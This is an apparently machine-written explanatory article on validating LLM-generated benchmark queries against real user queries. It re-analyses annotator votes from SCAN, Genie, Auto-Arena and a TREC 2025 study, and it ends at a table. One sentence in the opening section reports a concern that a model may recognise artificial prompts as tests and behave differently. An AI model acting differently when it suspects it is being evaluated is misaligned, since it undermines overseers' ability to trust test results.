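# Human comparisons of synthetic and real user queries as a check on LLM-generated evaluation sets

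## Why test queries written by a language model are compared with real ones

An evaluation set is a collection of queries or tasks that developers use to test a language model or a search system. A query is whatever a user types into the system, such as a question, an instruction or a few keywords. Developers run the system on every query in the set, score its answers, and use the scores to compare systems or decide whether to release a new version. People usually call a set with scoring rules a benchmark.

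Developers can write test queries by hand, copy them from exams or older benchmarks, collect them from users, or have a language model generate them. The last method has become common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% used items generated by a language model. The review covers papers up to 2024, so the share may well be higher now. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, companies generally test new models before release with a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and prompts from live products.

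Synthetic queries are written by a language model to stand in for queries users might send. Real queries are ones people sent to a working system for their own purposes. To show that the synthetic queries are good enough, developers often put some of them next to real ones and ask a few people, called annotators, which are better or more realistic. If the annotators prefer the synthetic queries or see no difference, the developers treat that as evidence that the benchmark is good.

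### Why developers generate queries

The obvious place to find real queries is the log of a system that people already use. Before launch there is no log. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, faced this problem with a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They surveyed students about questions they had recently needed answered, and ended up with 322 queries from 89 people. Google's Gemini Notebook gave them 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents at almost no cost. (Strictly speaking, even the 322 are not real queries, since the students supplied them for a survey. That is about as close as a developer can get before launch.)

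Once a system has users, privacy concerns make it harder to use their queries for testing. In 2006 the internet company AOL published some twenty million search queries from more than 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days reporters had traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia. AOL withdrew the file, but copies still circulate.

Published user queries can contain personal information even when users have consented and the data has been cleaned automatically. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who agreed to publication in return for free access. After WildChat's creators had removed the personal information they could find, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a detector on a sample of the data for *Trust No Bot* (2024). It still flagged something in over 70% of queries, mostly names of people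 and organizations. Some of those names may belong to characters in stories, so the figure probably overstates the harm. But almost 15% of queries also touched on a sensitive subject such as drug use or sexual preferences, which a search for names would miss. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's creators later scrubbed more of the data.

Most companies keep their logs private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, note that laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers. They tried WildChat as a substitute and found that it predicted how often three recent OpenAI models misbehaved in actual use to within a factor of about three on average. Public collections of real queries are therefore useful, but the predictions were far worse for failures that arise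 when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, because WildChat contains little of either.

Logs also contain few queries on rare topics. A developer who wants a separate score for an obscure programming language may find four relevant queries in a million. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave this shortage as one of two reasons for generating queries for their benchmark, which reports on many narrow skills. The other was contamination, which occurs when test items end up in a model's training data.

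A model trained on a test's items can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Training on similar items may have the same effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) experimented with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

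Newly generated items offer some protection against contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked for contamination by asking models to reconstruct hidden parts of test items, which should be hard for a model that has not memorized them. The paper concludes that its generated problems are robust to contamination, though some may contain a pattern that helps models guess. The protection weakens once a synthetic set is public, because later models can train on it.

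### Where a generated query starts

To generate test queries, developers usually give a language model a document, a real query, or a description of a user or topic.

Given a library web page explaining that readers may renew a book twice unless someone else has reserved it, a model might write, "How many times can I renew a book that nobody else is waiting for?" The developer knows in advance both the right answer and the page that contains it, as *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) points out. This makes the method popular for testing systems that look up documents before answering. Developers often add a persona to vary the style. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment, used personas ranging from early-career students to domain experts. DataMorgana, the question generator in the contest described in the *SIGIR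 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), offered novice, expert, researcher and journalist personas.

The weakness of starting from a document is that the generator is given the answer before it writes the question. Real users ask without having seen the answer, and they ask about things the documents don't cover. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of their students' queries to any single page.

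Starting from a real query, called the source query, avoids some of this. Suppose a user wrote, "make my cover letter sound less desperate." A model could keep the task but change the content, producing "Can you make this email to my landlord sound firmer but still polite?" The details are invented, but a real user wanted this kind of help. Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method. The developer still needs a stock of real queries, though, and has to make sure the rewriting removes private details.

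A language model can write queries from a description of a user, without documents or logs. Given "a retired teacher who has just started growing vegetables on a balcony," a model might write, "Which vegetables will grow in pots if I only get sun in the morning?" *Auto-Arena* (2024) used a similar instruction, telling its question-writing model to draft questions "likely for a user to ask in real life." Queries written this way depend entirely on the model's prediction of what such a person would ask.

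Developers have good reason to check the queries their models generate, because these tend to look different from real ones. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, generated queries averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for students' own. Their example of a generated question is a full sentence asking about the administrative requirements for next semester's registration. Students wrote things like "Timetable?" *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found real search queries shorter than synthetic ones, and *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found synthetic questions more specific and technical on three of the four datasets it compared. Sheahan and Carroll also worry that a model may recognize an artificial prompt as a test and behave differently because of it.

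### Judging queries alone or against real ones

In an absolute check, annotators accept, reject or rate each synthetic query on its own. In a comparative check, they judge it against something else, ideally a real query.

OP-Bench is a clear case of an absolute check. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wanted to know whether chatbots that remember their users make too much of what they remember, for example by bringing up someone's love of cooking in reply to a question about internet protocols. They had a language model write queries designed to provoke this fault, and an automatic filter cut 10,000 candidates to 4,289. Reviewers then saw each query with two unlabeled replies, one from a model with access to the user's history and one from a model without it. A query stayed in only if the reply that drew on the history seemed inappropriate next to the other. In the end 1,700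 queries survived, or 39.6%. (The reported steps do not quite add up. The first round left 3,075 queries, and a senior annotator ruled on the disputed 22.6% of those, which is about 695 and too few to bring the total down to 1,700.)

Hu and colleagues also compared ten generators, with 180 queries from each. Reviewers accepted 19.0% of the queries from the weakest, Qwen-Max, and 41.3% from the strongest, a reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers choosing a generator can use these rates to estimate how much of its output they will have to throw away.

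The reviewers' comparison provides little evidence about whether the queries are realistic. They compared replies, but they never compared a query with one that a user had sent. Queries were kept if they exposed the fault, which a query can do even if nobody would type it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic scenarios may miss the diversity of real users' behavior.

A more general problem with acceptance rates is that they lack a baseline. Whether 39.6% is low depends on how many real queries the same reviewers would have accepted under the same rule, which we can't learn by checking synthetic queries alone. Putting a real query alongside the synthetic one provides that baseline. The usual method is pairwise comparison, in which an annotator sees two queries and picks one or declares a tie.

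### Better, more realistic, or human

Picks one for what, though? Studies differ on this, and it matters a good deal.

Some researchers ask people to compare queries on quality, meaning how clear, well formed and useful as a test item each one is. Others ask about realism, or which query a real user would be more likely to send. Still others run an identification test, asking which query a human wrote. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators about quality and realism separately. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) used blind pairs to ask about the realism of search queries for scientific papers. *Auto-Arena* asked about authorship, showing people one question at a time and letting them answer that it was AI-generated, that it came from real life, or that they could not tell.

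It is easy to slide from one of these questions to another, so consider an invented pair. A real user of a help service typed:

"fone wont charge tryed 2 cables"

A language model wrote:

"My phone has stopped charging, even though I have tried two different cables. What could be causing this, and how can I fix it?"

An annotator could reasonably call the synthetic query better because it is clear and asks for something definite. If asked which query is more realistic, the same annotator might call it a tie, since a help service receives messages of both kinds. If asked which one a human wrote, they would probably choose the misspelled one. The annotator could give all three verdicts on the same pair without contradicting themselves.

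Which query is "better" depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to check whether a system copes with sloppy typing, a misspelled query is more useful than a correctly spelled one.

A query can also look human-written, or be human-written, and still be unrealistic. A developer can tell a model to add spelling mistakes, and the resulting query may pass for human-written while asking about something no user wants to know. A person paid to write twenty questions about an encyclopedia article will produce queries that are not real in the sense used here, and some of them will be very odd.

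Whether a query is good and whether a person wrote it are distinct judgments, but they can influence each other. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants who didn't know where the study's ten poems came from rated the AI-written ones higher than the human-written ones, 5.30 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. They also judged the AI-written poems human more often, 61% of the time against 55%. But participants who thought a poem was written by a human rated it 0.89 points higher, on average, than those who thought the same poem was written by AI. Beliefs about authorship at least partly caused this difference, because telling participants that named poets had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. People may care much less about who wrote a user query, but an annotator who suspects that a query is artificial may still mark it down for quality without meaning to.

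### What a benchmark's validity has to do with it

Developers do not run these comparisons out of curiosity about prose style. They want to show that the benchmark is valid.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a benchmark's scores. It depends on the conclusion as well as the test, so the same set of queries can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site. The top-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. Their scores are accurate and reproducible, but they don't establish that the models can code. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

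People usually want a synthetic evaluation set to support conclusions about real use, such as which system will serve its users better. Annotators' votes are evidence about the queries they saw, and it takes several more steps to reach a conclusion about systems. Comparing individual queries can also miss whole topics. In Kucia and Gawlik's data, questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of what students asked, but the synthetic set contained none. An annotator comparing pairs could miss this gap because they judge only the queries they are shown.

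What, then, does it show about a benchmark if people prefer its queries to real ones, or cannot tell the two apart?

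## SCAN: generated queries set against the real queries they were modelled on

SCAN is useful for this comparison because it pairs every synthetic query with a real one. In *From Rankings to Insights*, the first version of the paper, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to compare 20 generated queries with the real queries they were modelled on, and concluded that annotators "consistently preferred" the generated ones. They later renamed the project SCAN and published it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026 (Wang and colleagues, 2026).

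The votes support that conclusion for quality, with some reservations, but not for realism, where two of the five annotators favored the real queries and most judgments were ties.

### What SCAN needs queries for

Most benchmarks give a model one overall score. To report on narrower skills, Wang and colleagues sorted queries into six domains (writing, roleplay, knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning) and divided each domain into increasingly narrow types, which they call tags. For example, coding includes markup languages, which include XML, a format for storing structured data. In their first round of results, a version of GPT-4o ranked sixth of 17 models overall but first on XML.

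A finding like that is worth little if it rests on two or three queries, so they made sure that each of their 2,082 tags had at least 19. They managed this with only 3,343 queries because one query can carry many tags. (For the numbers to work, the average query must carry about a dozen.)

To check that 19 queries were enough, SCAN took the tags with more than 32 queries, drew smaller samples from each tag 20 times, and ranked the 17 models on every sample. With 19 queries per sample, the average correlation between rankings was above 0.9, so different samples of synthetic queries put the models in much the same order. The experiment included no real queries, so it doesn't show whether they would produce that order too.

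### From four real queries to one synthetic query

Wang and colleagues generate SCAN's queries with a component they call RealMix. It starts from real queries by Chatbot Arena users, which the Arena team had released for a competition. A language model, QwQ-32B, gave each query a domain, a set of tags and a quality rating.

The rating came from seven yes-or-no questions. Four are the same in every domain: whether the query is clear, whether it gives a model enough information to answer, whether it is complex, and whether someone would really ask it. The other three vary by domain. For coding, they cover problem-solving, specialist knowledge and specific requirements such as a programming language or a time limit. For roleplay, they cover interaction between characters, emotional involvement and creativity. The researchers told the model to answer yes in borderline cases for writing, roleplay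 and knowledge, but no for coding, which made the coding standard somewhat stricter.

Any query with at least four yeses counted as high quality, and about 31,000 passed. The paper does not report how many queries the researchers screened. *WSDM-Cup-Multilingual-Chatbot-Arena*, a copy of the competition data that the user baohao posted on Hugging Face, has 48,400 rows. If the researchers screened the same rows, they kept roughly two thirds.

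For each query it tries to write, RealMix then draws four queries from this pool. One is the reference query, which supplies the tags. A language model picks out some real-world details, such as people, objects or settings, from the other three and writes a new query that uses those details and fits the tags. If the model finds no suitable details, RealMix discards the attempt.

Suppose the reference query is an invented one, "Write a polite complaint to the airline that lost my suitcase," with tags for formal writing and email. The three content queries ask why a new dishwasher is leaking, what to see in Lisbon, and how to fix a spreadsheet formula. RealMix might produce:

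"My new dishwasher flooded the kitchen nine days after the shop installed it, and the repair technician has missed two appointments. Write a formal email to the shop that explains what happened and asks for a full refund."

The suitcase has gone. All that remains of the reference query is the kind of help its author wanted.

The reference query contributes only its tags, but it is needed because some combinations of tags never occur in practice. A program that picked tags at random could easily produce a request for a legal contract in the style of a horror story. Taking the whole combination from a real query guarantees that at least one person wanted something of that type.

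The generating model is given the text of the reference query, however, and the new query must be at least as long as the reference. It must also be "complex and challenging," ask for one thing only, and make sense without further information, but it needs to fit only some of the tags. These rules matter a good deal for the human study.

To avoid depending on one model, Wang and colleagues generated queries with three: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-pro. They then ran each new query through the same tagging and quality procedure as the real ones, using a model picked at random from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, and discarded those that failed. They don't report how many failed, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with the 39.6% for OP-Bench. Of the 3,343 queries in the final set, 1,108 (about a third) are writing tasks and only 245 are reasoning tasks. The average length is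 881, apparently in characters, or about one long paragraph.

The samples in the paper are uneven. In one, the user asks the model to play a dead grandfather, an artist from a small coastal town, and tell a bedtime story about his friend Vanya and the old trams. The request is odd, but people do ask chatbots for this sort of thing. Another asks how a greenhouse gas's absorption of infrared light affects heat transfer in a gas turbine or heat exchanger, and what to do about it. This reads like a climate question and an engineering question forced together. A third is a multiple-choice programming question about removing quotation marks from text in Java. It doesn't seem to qualify as complex and challenging, though a student might well paste it into a chatbot.

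The greenhouse gas query shows a risk of the method. The task type and every detail in a RealMix query may come from what real people typed, but in a combination nobody would ask for. An automatic check for real-world application is supposed to catch such cases, and human annotators can test whether it does.

### What the annotators saw

Four of the five annotators held master's degrees and one held a PhD. Each received a spreadsheet with 20 rows, and each row contained a generated query and its reference query in random order. They judged each pair once for quality and once for realism, entering 1 if the first query was better, 2 if the second was better, 3 if both were inadequate, and 4 if both were excellent.

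Wang and colleagues count the last two answers as ties. The scheme has no option for two queries that are equally mediocre, so an annotator with such a pair had to rate both too high, rate both too low or pick a winner. But it does separate two kinds of tie that most studies combine. "Both excellent" accounted for 37 of the 42 ties on quality and 47 of the 52 on realism.

The pairing holds the type of task roughly constant. A generated coding question does not win just because it is up against a request for a poem. Topic, length and level of detail are free to vary, though. In the invented example, annotators would be comparing a complaint about a suitcase with a complaint about a dishwasher, and they might prefer the second simply because it has more in it. (Seeing a query beside its source can also change how people judge it, which is a problem for every study of this design.)

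The wording of the realism question is a more serious problem. The paper's main text says the question was which query is more likely to occur in real-world scenarios, but the questionnaire asked annotators to evaluate whether each query "appears to be human-authored." The misspelled message about a phone charger showed that these are different questions. The "realism" votes are therefore closer to an identification test than the paper suggests, and are weaker evidence about what users send.

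The questionnaire also introduced each pair as "two questions generated by different strategies." This kept the comparison blind by hiding that one of the two came from a user. It may also have led to more ties, because annotators who believed that a program wrote both queries had little reason to look hard for the human one.

### The votes

These are the counts for each annotator, with the two kinds of tie added together.

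| Annotator | Quality: generated better | Quality: original better | Quality: tie | Realism: generated better | Realism: original better | Realism: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| **Total** | **49** | **9** | **42** | **27** | **21** | **52** |

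On quality, all five annotators chose the generated query more often than the original, and two never chose the original. "Consistently preferred" is therefore a fair description of the direction of the preference, but a less fair one of its frequency, because the generated query won just under half of the judgments and annotators 4 and 5 called most pairs a tie.

The annotators disagreed about which queries were more realistic. Generated queries led 27 to 21 overall, but this lead came from annotators 4 and 5, who saw a difference least often and together gave 11 votes to generated queries and none to the originals. Among the other three annotators, the originals led 21 to 16. Annotator 2 favored the originals 10 to 8, annotator 3 favored them 7 to 3, and annotator 1 was almost evenly split.

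The annotators clearly had different thresholds for calling a tie. On realism, annotator 2 declared 2 ties in 20 pairs and annotator 5 declared 16. Perhaps annotator 2 was better at spotting signs of machine writing, or just disliked calling ties. The total of 52 ties depends on these habits as much as on the queries, and a different five people could easily have produced 30 or 70.

### Could chance explain the margins?

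Wang and colleagues report no significance test. The calculations from here on are not theirs, but they use only the published counts.

The sign test suits this kind of data. It sets ties aside and gives the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each remaining vote were a fair coin toss. Annotator 5's realism votes went 4 to 0 in favor of the generated queries. Four tosses come up all heads one time in 16 and all tails one time in 16, so the p-value is one in eight, or 0.125. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

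Judges picked a winner on overall realism in 48 judgments, and 27 of those favored the generated query. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly half the time (p is about 0.47). The data give no reason to think that people find the generated queries more realistic than the originals.

The votes don't show that the generated and original queries are equally realistic, either. With 48 votes, a 95% confidence interval for the generated queries' share of the decided judgments runs from about 42% to 69%, which includes both a modest preference for the originals and a strong preference for the generated queries.

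On quality, however, the generated query won 49 of 58 decided judgments. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in eleven million tries, but this figure greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the 58 votes as independent.

### A hundred judgments of twenty pairs

The study collected 100 judgments on each question, but all five annotators appear, from the description, to have judged the same 20 pairs. If one of the original queries is garbled, all five will probably vote against it, so a single bad original adds five votes for the generated queries.

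Statisticians in medicine and education deal with this problem all the time, because patients who share a clinic, or students who share a class, tend to resemble one another. The extreme case appears in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*: if everyone in a group is identical, measuring a second member adds nothing. The usual correction is the design effect, for which the formula in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* is

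design effect = 1 + r(m − 1)

Here m is the number of measurements in each group, and r is the correlation between measurements in the same group. Dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the number of independent measurements that would carry the same information.

In SCAN's study, each pair has five judgments, so the design effect is 1 + 4r. If the annotators' votes on a pair were unrelated, r would be 0 and the 100 judgments would count as 100 independent ones. If r were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the judgments would count as about 33. If all five annotators always agreed, r would be 1 and the judgments would count as 20, one for each pair.

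The quality result still holds after this correction, at least roughly. With r at 0.5, the 58 decided votes count as about 19. If the proportions stay the same, about 16 of those favor the generated query, and p is about 0.004. In the worst case, the votes count as about 12, split 10 to 2, and p is about 0.04. The realism result was not significant even before the correction.

Votes by the same person are also related, since an annotator who likes long, detailed questions will apply that preference to all 20 rows. A cautious approach is to count people instead of votes. All five annotators leaned toward the generated queries on quality. If each were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way one time in 16. This is a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest this test can produce with five annotators. The evidence is therefore good that these annotators preferred these generated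 queries, but much weaker that other annotators would.

Calculating r would be better than guessing it, but that requires each annotator's answer on each pair, and the paper gives only totals. Wang and colleagues released the evaluation set and the code for RealMix, but the repository's guide does not mention the individual answers from the human study.

The totals in the table don't show how often two annotators gave the same answer for the same pair. On quality, annotator 1 chose the generated query 11 times, "both excellent" 8 times and "both inadequate" once. Annotator 4's counts were 7, 11 and 2. These two could have agreed on as many as 16 of the 20 pairs, or on none. Measures of inter-annotator agreement such as Cohen's kappa therefore can't be calculated from these totals.

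Annotator 2 declared only 2 ties on realism and annotator 5 declared 16, so annotator 5 saw a tie on at least 14 pairs where annotator 2 picked a winner. Agreement between the two was poor, whatever their answers on individual pairs.

The human study covers only 20 pairs from a set of 3,343 queries. That is 0.6% of the set, or about three pairs per domain if the researchers spread them evenly. The researchers do not explain how they chose the pairs. If they drew them at random, the results apply to the whole set with a wide margin of error, but if they picked good examples, the results may not apply to it at all.

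### The same filter on both sides

Suppose that the quality result is real, and that other annotators would repeat it on other pairs. It is still partly built in.

The questionnaire gave annotators three signs of poor quality: "oversimplification, incompleteness, or unclear phrasing." The generating model had instructions to make each query complex and self-contained. The checking model then checked whether each query was complex, complete and clear, among other things, and RealMix discarded queries that met too few of the criteria. So the annotators judged the generated queries on much the same points that the models had written and selected them for. The people who typed the original queries had no such instructions and wrote only as much as they thought they needed to get an answer.

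The originals had also passed the quality filter, so the generated queries won 49 to 9 against real queries that a model had already judged good. In one respect this makes the result more impressive. The human vote is also the only part of the quality control that did not rely on language models. Models wrote, tagged and approved the queries, and could have approved ones that people find confusing or silly. In the 20 pairs, this mostly did not happen. Annotators rated the generated query worse than the original in only 9 of 100 judgments, and called both inadequate in 5. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who need clear, detailed test questions on narrow topics.

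Screening the original queries makes the comparison a weaker test of realism, because it removes much of what users ordinarily send. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, had a language model score more than a million Arena prompts on seven criteria much like SCAN's. Only about 20% met six or more. The prompt "hello" met none, and "what is cake" met one. Greetings are common on the site because many people begin by saying hello to see what happens. When the researchers capped the most common prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, at 25 copies each, they removed 8.6% of all votes.

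A filter that requires four yeses out of seven should remove nearly all such queries. The originals that remain are clearer and more elaborate, and probably also look the most like a language model's work. When annotators could not tell which of two queries looked more human, they were comparing synthetic queries with an unusually polished selection of real ones.

There are good reasons to filter. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used an earlier filter of this kind on WildChat and compared the result with 250 prompts drawn from WildChat at random. They had a language model judge the answers to both sets, and checked the resulting rankings of models against the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The filtered set's ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with the human one, and the random set's only 0.455. A developer with a small budget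 who wants to tell strong models from weak ones should probably not spend it on "hello." (Whether that makes quality the right standard for a benchmark is a larger question, taken up later.)

In the same experiment, the two sets of real queries produced quite different model rankings, even though both consisted entirely of prompts from real users of the same service. A synthetic query that resembles the filtered prompts may therefore be a poor substitute for the unfiltered ones.

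SCAN's human study could easily be repeated with reference queries drawn from Arena before any filtering. The generated queries would probably win on quality by even more, since some of the real queries would be greetings and half-finished sentences. The real queries might well win on realism.

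## Genie, Auto-Arena and TREC 2025: guessing which query a human wrote

SCAN's questionnaire asked whether each query seemed human-written, and the researchers counted the answers as votes on realism. Other teams have explicitly tested whether judges can identify which queries a human wrote. Because researchers know who wrote each query, they can score the judges' answers and compare the result with chance, which they can't do with votes on quality or realism.

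Three teams have run tests like this, two in 2024 on questions from Genie and Auto-Arena, and one more recently on long queries generated for a 2025 search contest. In each test, at least some judges seem to have noticed a difference between the synthetic and human items, though they did not always know how to interpret it. The results are therefore less favorable than all three teams' conclusion that their synthetic queries pass for human ones.

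### Genie: one expert and pairs of questions

In *Genie*, Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) set out to generate training data, but developers could use the same questions as test items. They gave a language model a passage and four worked examples, and had it write a question and answer based on the passage. In the paper's illustration, a passage about the dog in the 1939 film *The Wizard of Oz* leads to the question "What breed of dog was Toto in the Wizard of Oz?" Automatic filters then discarded pairs that were badly formatted, unsupported by the passage, or scored poorly by a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

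To test whether the questions sounded natural, the researchers compared them with human-written ones from three datasets. ELI5 contains questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, NQ contains questions that people typed into Google, and ASQA contains ambiguous questions with long, carefully written answers. The researchers paired each human question with a synthetic one based on the same content. A single annotator, a native English speaker with a master's degree, picked the question in each pair that they believed a human had written.

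The annotator picked the synthetic question in 72% of cases for ELI5, 63% for NQ and 49% for ASQA.

A person guessing at random would pick the synthetic question in about 50% of pairs. Whether 63% is distinguishable from chance depends on the number of pairs, which is unclear from the paper. Its sample of "100 questions from ELI5, ASQA, and NQ" could mean 100 from each dataset or 100 altogether. With 100 pairs from NQ, guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 63 to 37 about once in 80 tries (p is about 0.01). With 33 pairs, the nearest split is 21 to 12, and p is about 0.16, which is compatible with guessing.

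The larger sample is more likely, because no whole number of pairs out of 33 or 34 comes to 49%. The ELI5 result is distinguishable from chance at either sample size.

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that their questions are more natural and human-like than those from Reddit and Google, and indistinguishable from the expert-written questions in ASQA. The ASQA claim is shaky because, even with 100 pairs, a result of 49% is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 59%. Also, the careful writing in ASQA went into the answers, and its questions come from Google searches by way of an older dataset, AmbigQA.

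### What a score below chance means

The claim about Reddit and Google has a more basic problem. If the annotator picked the synthetic question as the human one 72% of the time, they were right only 28% of the time. If Genie's questions had matched the Reddit questions perfectly, the annotator would have had to guess and would have scored about 50%. To score 28% over many pairs, they must have noticed a difference between the two kinds of question and taken it as a sign of the wrong author. Someone who noticed the same difference and drew the opposite conclusion would have scored 72%.

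So the ELI5 result is evidence that the synthetic questions differed from the human ones and that this annotator was wrong about how people write on Reddit, not that the synthetic questions were more realistic.

A synthetic question can be more typical of human writing than most human questions are. If a model always wrote the most ordinary question possible, each of its questions would look very human, while many of the real ones would look strange. A judge who knew how both sources write would then treat strangeness as a sign of a human writer and do better than chance. Such a judge could be unlucky on a few pairs but couldn't score below 50% on average. A set made up entirely of typical questions would also poorly represent what users send.

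Experiments provide good evidence that people misread the signs in this way. In Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written online profiles like those on Airbnb, dating sites and freelancing sites. In the three main experiments, they were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither a cash bonus for accuracy nor immediate feedback on each answer helped.

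The profiles did contain usable clues. A separate group of people marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without having to say who wrote them, and a simple rule based on those marks identified the author 58.8% of the time. The judges used these clues too, but they also tended to take grammatical mistakes, long words and rare word pairs as signs of AI, when all three were more common in the human profiles.

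Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these mistakes. They generated many profiles and kept the 20% that a classifier predicted people would take for human. New participants called these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that humans had written. The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old, but the experiment shows that a high "human" score can come from matching judges' expectations of human writing, whether or not those expectations are correct.

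Genie doesn't report what misled its annotator, but the tidiness of the synthetic questions is a plausible explanation. Questions from Reddit and Google are often clumsy, and someone who expects people to write clear, complete questions would pick the synthetic one as human. The passages may also have misled the annotator. ELI5 attached documents to the Reddit questions afterwards, and found that these were enough to answer only 65% of them. If the annotator could see the passage, which Genie doesn't specify, some of the human questions would have seemed not to fit it.

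### Auto-Arena: two volunteers who could decline to answer

*Auto-Arena* ranks language models by having them debate generated questions in front of a panel of other models. To test whether the questions resemble real ones, the researchers showed 30 synthetic and 30 "real-life" mathematics questions to two volunteers who frequently use language models. The volunteers saw the questions one at a time and could answer "cannot tell."

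Sixteen of the real-life questions came from college entrance exams, four came from a mathematics competition, and experts wrote the other ten for a benchmark, so none was a real user's query. Mathematics also leaves little room for personal style. For example, Auto-Arena generated a question about how to solve the differential equation dy/dx + 2y = e^(−2x) given that y(0) = 1, and an examiner would phrase it in much the same way.

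| | Correct | Incorrect | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Volunteer 2 | 38.9% | 11.9% | 49.2% |

The researchers conclude that people most likely cannot tell the difference. This fits the first volunteer, who was right as often as wrong, but not the second. The percentages correspond to 59 judgments (one question seems to have dropped out). The second volunteer got 23 right and 7 wrong, and someone guessing at random would get a split at least that uneven about once in 200 tries.

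Volunteer 2's score of 38.9% looks poor only because volunteers could decline to answer. Someone who answered half the questions by guessing would be correct on about 25% of the total. Volunteer 2 did much better, so they could apparently tell some of the questions apart and mostly knew which ones.

*Auto-Arena* also reports a Cohen's kappa of −0.11 between the volunteers, which means they agreed slightly less than they would have by chance. The paper treats this as further evidence that the questions are hard to tell apart, but agreement will also be low if one volunteer can tell the questions apart and the other is guessing. The paper does not break down the errors by type of question, so we can't know whether the volunteers more often mistook synthetic questions for real ones or the reverse.

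In a separate experiment in the same paper, GPT-4 Turbo debated Claude 3 Haiku on both sets of questions. It won 80.00% of the debates on synthetic questions and 75.86% on human-written ones, a difference of only about 4 percentage points. This comparison is more relevant to a developer than guesses about authorship because it concerns the test results.

It is still weak evidence. With about 30 debates per set, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 25 points in one direction or 17 in the other. GPT-4 Turbo was also much stronger than Haiku and would probably have won on almost any set of questions, so two models of similar strength would have made a harder test. And the generated question only opens the debate, after which the models ask each other follow-up questions.

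### TREC 2025: a 44% error rate

The most recent of the three tests examined queries from a benchmark that outside teams have used. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) runs contests for search systems, called tracks. Its 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems look up documents before answering, used 105 long synthetic queries called narratives.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026) describe how they generated the queries in *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*. They grouped short search queries from earlier TREC datasets by topic and treated each group as if one person had typed it in a single session. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two or three sentences describing what that person wanted, then each rewrote the other's version. A human picked the best of the four results.

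One group of queries included "what does a grassroots organization mean" and "meaning of community in science." The narrative made from it begins, "I want a thorough understanding of what makes up a community," and continues with questions about civilized communities, boundaries, priorities, preparedness and nation-building. The instructions to the models suggested adding a topic from outside the group. The narrative is fluent, but possibly nobody has ever wanted to know all of this at once, and asking people to guess whether a human wrote it would probably not reveal that problem.

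Upadhyay and colleagues took human-written narratives for comparison from a 2006 TREC track. Those narratives are in the third person and describe what "the analyst" would like to know, such as what is being done to stop drug traffickers from using Bonaire as a transit point. Raters could easily have told them apart from the synthetic narratives, which were in the first person. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 rewrite 25 of the synthetic narratives in the 2006 style. The rewritten narrative about communities begins, "The analyst is interested in definitions of 'community' across contexts."

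The rewriting made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that the raters never saw the texts used in the benchmark. GPT-5 had changed the voice and was allowed to drop information. At best, the study can show that a model can imitate a narrative from 2006, but not that the benchmark's narratives resemble the long messages people now send to chatbots.

Three raters, whom the paper thanks by name, labeled each of the 50 narratives as human, automated or "not sure." The researchers took the majority verdict:

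| Who wrote the narrative | Called human | Called automated | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person (25 narratives) | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| A language model (25 narratives) | 11 | 12 | 2 |

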